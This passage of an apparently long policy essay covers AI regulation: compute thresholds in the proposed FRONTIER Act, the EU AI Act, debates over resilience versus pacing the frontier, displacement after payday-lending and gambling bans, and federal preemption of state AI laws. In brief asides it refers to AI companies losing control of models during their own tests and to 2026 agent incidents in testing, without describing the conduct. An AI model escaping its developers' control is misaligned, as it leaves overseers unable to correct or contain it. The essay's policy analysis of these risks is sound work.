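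Moonshot has since released the model's weights, the numbers it runs on, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A filter on Moonshot's service won't affect those users, and they can train the model further on whatever material the company left out. We can't tell from the test result how hard that would be. Measuring that difficulty would be the most useful next step, because leaving material out of training is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after its release.

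### The trouble with counting computing power

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful models need to define which models a law covers. The most common criterion is training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. A company can estimate it before training starts, without debating what the model might be able to do.

The main American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, uses this trigger. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a transparency report when deploying it and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties depend on money as well:

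- Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

The government could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require new findings.

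But the 10²⁶ threshold may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would seem to fall outside the definition of a frontier model. Anthropic could still count as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the transparency reports and emergency orders apply to individual frontier models.

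Better training methods will make this worse. Suppose training becomes five times as efficient each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after. The bill lets officials raise the threshold by rule but doesn't appear to let them lower it, though they are more likely to need to lower it.

A spending threshold would be harder to evade than a compute threshold, since the companies that advance the frontier also spend enormous sums. A threshold based on measured capability would be closer to what the public cares about, but tests have their own problems. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that "safe enough" is extremely difficult to define and that developers might tune models to pass the required tests. A sensible law could use compute only to decide whose models must be tested, and use the results to decide what else the developer must do.

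Whatever the trigger, a law like this would barely affect the four industries. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The $120 million theft from Balancer is far below the dollar threshold. If a million gamblers each lost an extra $1,000, their losses would total $1 billion, but not in a single incident.

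### How the EU AI Act combines both approaches

The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on a list of high-risk ones and requires disclosure for some others. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American proposal's figure, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

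The high-risk list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that decide who gets public benefits, where some of the worst cases of automated harm have occurred. It does not include gambling offers or supplement advertising. The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the areas the list already covers, which include neither gambling nor advertising.

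| Part of the Act | Does it cover the four industries? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability | Possibly some betting offers | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Only indirectly | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later |
| Disclosure of deepfakes | Imitated doctors, perhaps invented ones | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses | Credit scoring for short-term loans | 2 December 2027 |

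The Act originally set the last date as 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone it, so European borrowers will wait longer for these protections.

The ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't name addiction, so a regulator would have to argue that a gambling disorder counts as a disability or that the operator was exploiting debt. The disclosure rule is also incomplete, because the Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events. That definition clearly covers a fake video of a real professor, but less clearly one of an invented cardiologist. New York's law on synthetic performers covers invented people but not fakes of real ones.

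The EU Act has detailed rules for payday lending, where AI has added the least documented harm, and very few for supplements, where invented doctors are common. A list of high-risk uses reflects what lawmakers were worried about when they wrote it. The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because European law on medicines, advertising and online platforms already forbids much of what these invented doctors are used for, and the Act's drafters may have seen no reason to repeat it.

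Curl and Rozenshtein cite a related criticism by the legal scholar Samuel Carey, who thinks the Act's rules for models leave a "regulatory blind spot" because risks appear only once somebody builds a model into a system and uses it. His argument is persuasive for betting offers but less so for the 2026 agent incidents, some of which happened in tests before any customer had the model.

### Resilience, pacing and precision

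Three recent works take different positions on where to intervene, though they agree on more than their supporters tend to.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands can be only part of the defence. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to that defence, and they call it the most neglected part today.

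They don't want to protect existing institutions from all change, and they criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars. Someone who agrees with their essay would probably welcome a register that platforms can use to check doctors' names, and be wary of a blanket ban on AI in health advertising.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully they train it and whether they will hold it back. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a developer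 might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build more powerful AI first.

Curl and Rozenshtein advise identifying the harm precisely and then targeting whoever is best placed to prevent it, but they don't endorse a particular policy. They recommend strengthening defences over restricting capabilities where possible, which puts them closer to Kapoor and colleagues. They accept that restriction is sometimes the only option, as with nuclear weapons.

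Amodei's best reply to Kapoor and colleagues uses their own premise that organisations change slowly. If they do, they will also be slow to build defences. If a hospital takes three years to replace its software and a model that can break into it is only a year away, the hospital will still be vulnerable when the model arrives. Slowing the model would protect the hospital better than telling it to hurry. Resilience also does little about an AI company losing control of a model in its own tests, when the public doesn't know there is anything to defend against.

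The best reply to Amodei is that slowing a few American companies won't keep the capability scarce. Moonshot's model is already public, and its hacking score rose by 48 points in one generation even though the company tried to limit it. A delay is valuable only if somebody uses the time to repair the hospital's software, and Amodei's five elements are mostly about developers. But he also expects AI to be among the best tools for defence, and his wider plan includes coordination with China.

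Another question is who benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but notes that Amodei's company is winning that race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. A leaked bill added to the suspicion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Anthropic's confidential draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic confirmed the draft, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill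 after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise it. In his November essay, published afterwards, Amodei asks for more than the draft contained.

The advice to be precise also has a weakness, because regulators often get the information they need after the harm has occurred. Curl and Rozenshtein concede that prevention may be essential when a harm moves fast. Their approach suits betting offers, where a regulator can study account records and adjust the rule next year, but it is poorly suited to a fast-spreading cyberattack.

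The three positions therefore conflict mainly over the last column of the first table, since hardly anyone thinks slowing frontier training is the way to stop a fake cardiologist.

### What happens after rules tighten

Displacement decides how much a closed gap is worth. If a rule stops 1,000 harmful transactions and 600 reappear elsewhere, it has prevented 400. But those that move may become more harmful. If each of the 600 does one and a half times as much damage, the rule has prevented the equivalent of only 100. In general, a rule backfires when

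share displaced × harm after moving ÷ harm before moving > 1

Suppose gambling at an unlicensed casino does twice as much harm as the same gambling at a licensed one. A restriction on licensed casinos would then increase total harm if more than half of the gambling it stops moves to unlicensed sites.

Studies of lending restrictions have found a good deal of displacement. *Consumer Borrowing after Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) compared American states as their laws changed. The restrictions reduced payday lending, but borrowers turned to other expensive credit, such as pawnshop loans, rather than to cheaper forms such as credit cards. The shift was smaller among the poorest borrowers, who may have borrowed less instead.

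Zinman reached a similar conclusion in *Restricting consumer credit access* (2010), which surveyed payday borrowers before and after Oregon capped rates in 2007 and used neighbouring Washington for comparison. After the cap, many Oregon borrowers overdrew their bank accounts or paid bills late. They were also more likely than Washington borrowers to report that their finances had got worse. The survey covered only the first months after the cap, so it can't show whether people were better off once they had adjusted.

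Norway had more success with a gambling ban, removing all slot machines in July 2007. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned* (Lund, 2009) found that people who had used the machines gambled less afterwards and had fewer gambling problems, with few signs that they had switched to other games. The change was largest among frequent players.

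The difference is most likely due to whether a close substitute was available. Oregon borrowers still had bills to pay and could overdraw their bank accounts to pay them. Norwegians who had played the machines in local shops found nothing similar nearby, and phone casinos were not yet widespread. The same ban might achieve less now, because online slot machines are a much closer substitute than anything available in 2007. Norway also removed the machines everywhere at once, while American states act one at a time.

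None of these studies involved AI, but they suggest what to expect. A banned account for an invented doctor can be replaced in minutes, and a human actor can read the same script, so invented doctors have perfect substitutes. If regulators ban only AI-tailored bonuses, gambling operators can still award bonuses based on ordinary spending thresholds. If they ban all bonuses for at-risk customers, those customers could get them only from offshore sites. Payment firms are the hardest to replace, because a scammer can open a new account in an afternoon but still needs a way to receive money.

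As with the brokers who moved into insurance, nobody will detect displacement without looking where the activity may have moved. For betting offers, that means tracking visits to unlicensed sites as well as complaints about licensed ones.

### Who may close the gaps in the United States?

Most of the American rules discussed so far come from states, and the federal government has spent a year trying to limit them. Preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Depending on its wording, a federal preemption law could leave state rules on AI in betting and lending in place or override them.

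In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* A ban that broad would probably have stopped states from enforcing any rule written specifically for AI-generated performers or AI-tailored bets.

President Trump then tried executive action, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025 he issued an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that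 the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. An executive order can't void a state statute by itself, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress.

But pressure can weaken or stop state AI rules without a court ruling. Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as lending. Industry attacked it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lenders will have to tell applicants when an automated system plays a material part in a decision, explain a refusal within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Applicants can't sue, and through 2029 companies get a chance to fix violations before facing penalties. In Utah, a bill on frontier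 AI died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The argument for a single federal standard goes beyond self-interest. A developer generally sells the same model in every state, and 50 different testing regimes could cost a great deal without making the model any safer. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act, which he and Trahan introduced, as a way to prevent such a patchwork. The argument is much weaker for rules on how AI is used. Gambling and lending companies already adapt their products to each state's law, and a rule about bonuses is no harder to follow when AI chooses them.

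The FRONTIER Act roughly follows that distinction. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. It would preserve general laws, protections for children and state rules about how businesses and individuals use AI. A safety group criticized an earlier draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), for doing too little about advanced AI. The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the bill in July. That change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

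ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, still objects that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the market for outside verifiers would take years to develop, leaving the public without either protection in the meantime. It also objects that the preemption has no end date and that loose drafting might let courts extend it to laws that protect patients and consumers. In lending, an app company like Dave, which both develops its model and uses it on customers, could argue that a state rule about the model is a rule for developers and therefore preempted. That argument should fail under the bill as summarised, because refusing someone a $200 advance isn't a catastrophic risk, but a state might have to spend two years in court to establish that.

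Trahan's latest summary, from 19 November 2026, goes further and calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. Somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective, which could be hard when a state rule has stricter audits but slower incident reports than the federal law.

No AI bill is close to passing. Eleven had left committee by September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of Congress in January. Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) expects this to improve the prospects for AI legislation, though Trump may be unwilling to sign it.

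States can avoid much of this dispute by writing rules that don't mention AI, such as a ban on bonuses for at-risk gamblers or on ads featuring a doctor who isn't on the medical register. Such rules are harder to attack as AI regulation, but they wouldn't help with harms that only a very capable model can cause. The federal government has a much better claim to set the rules for those harms.
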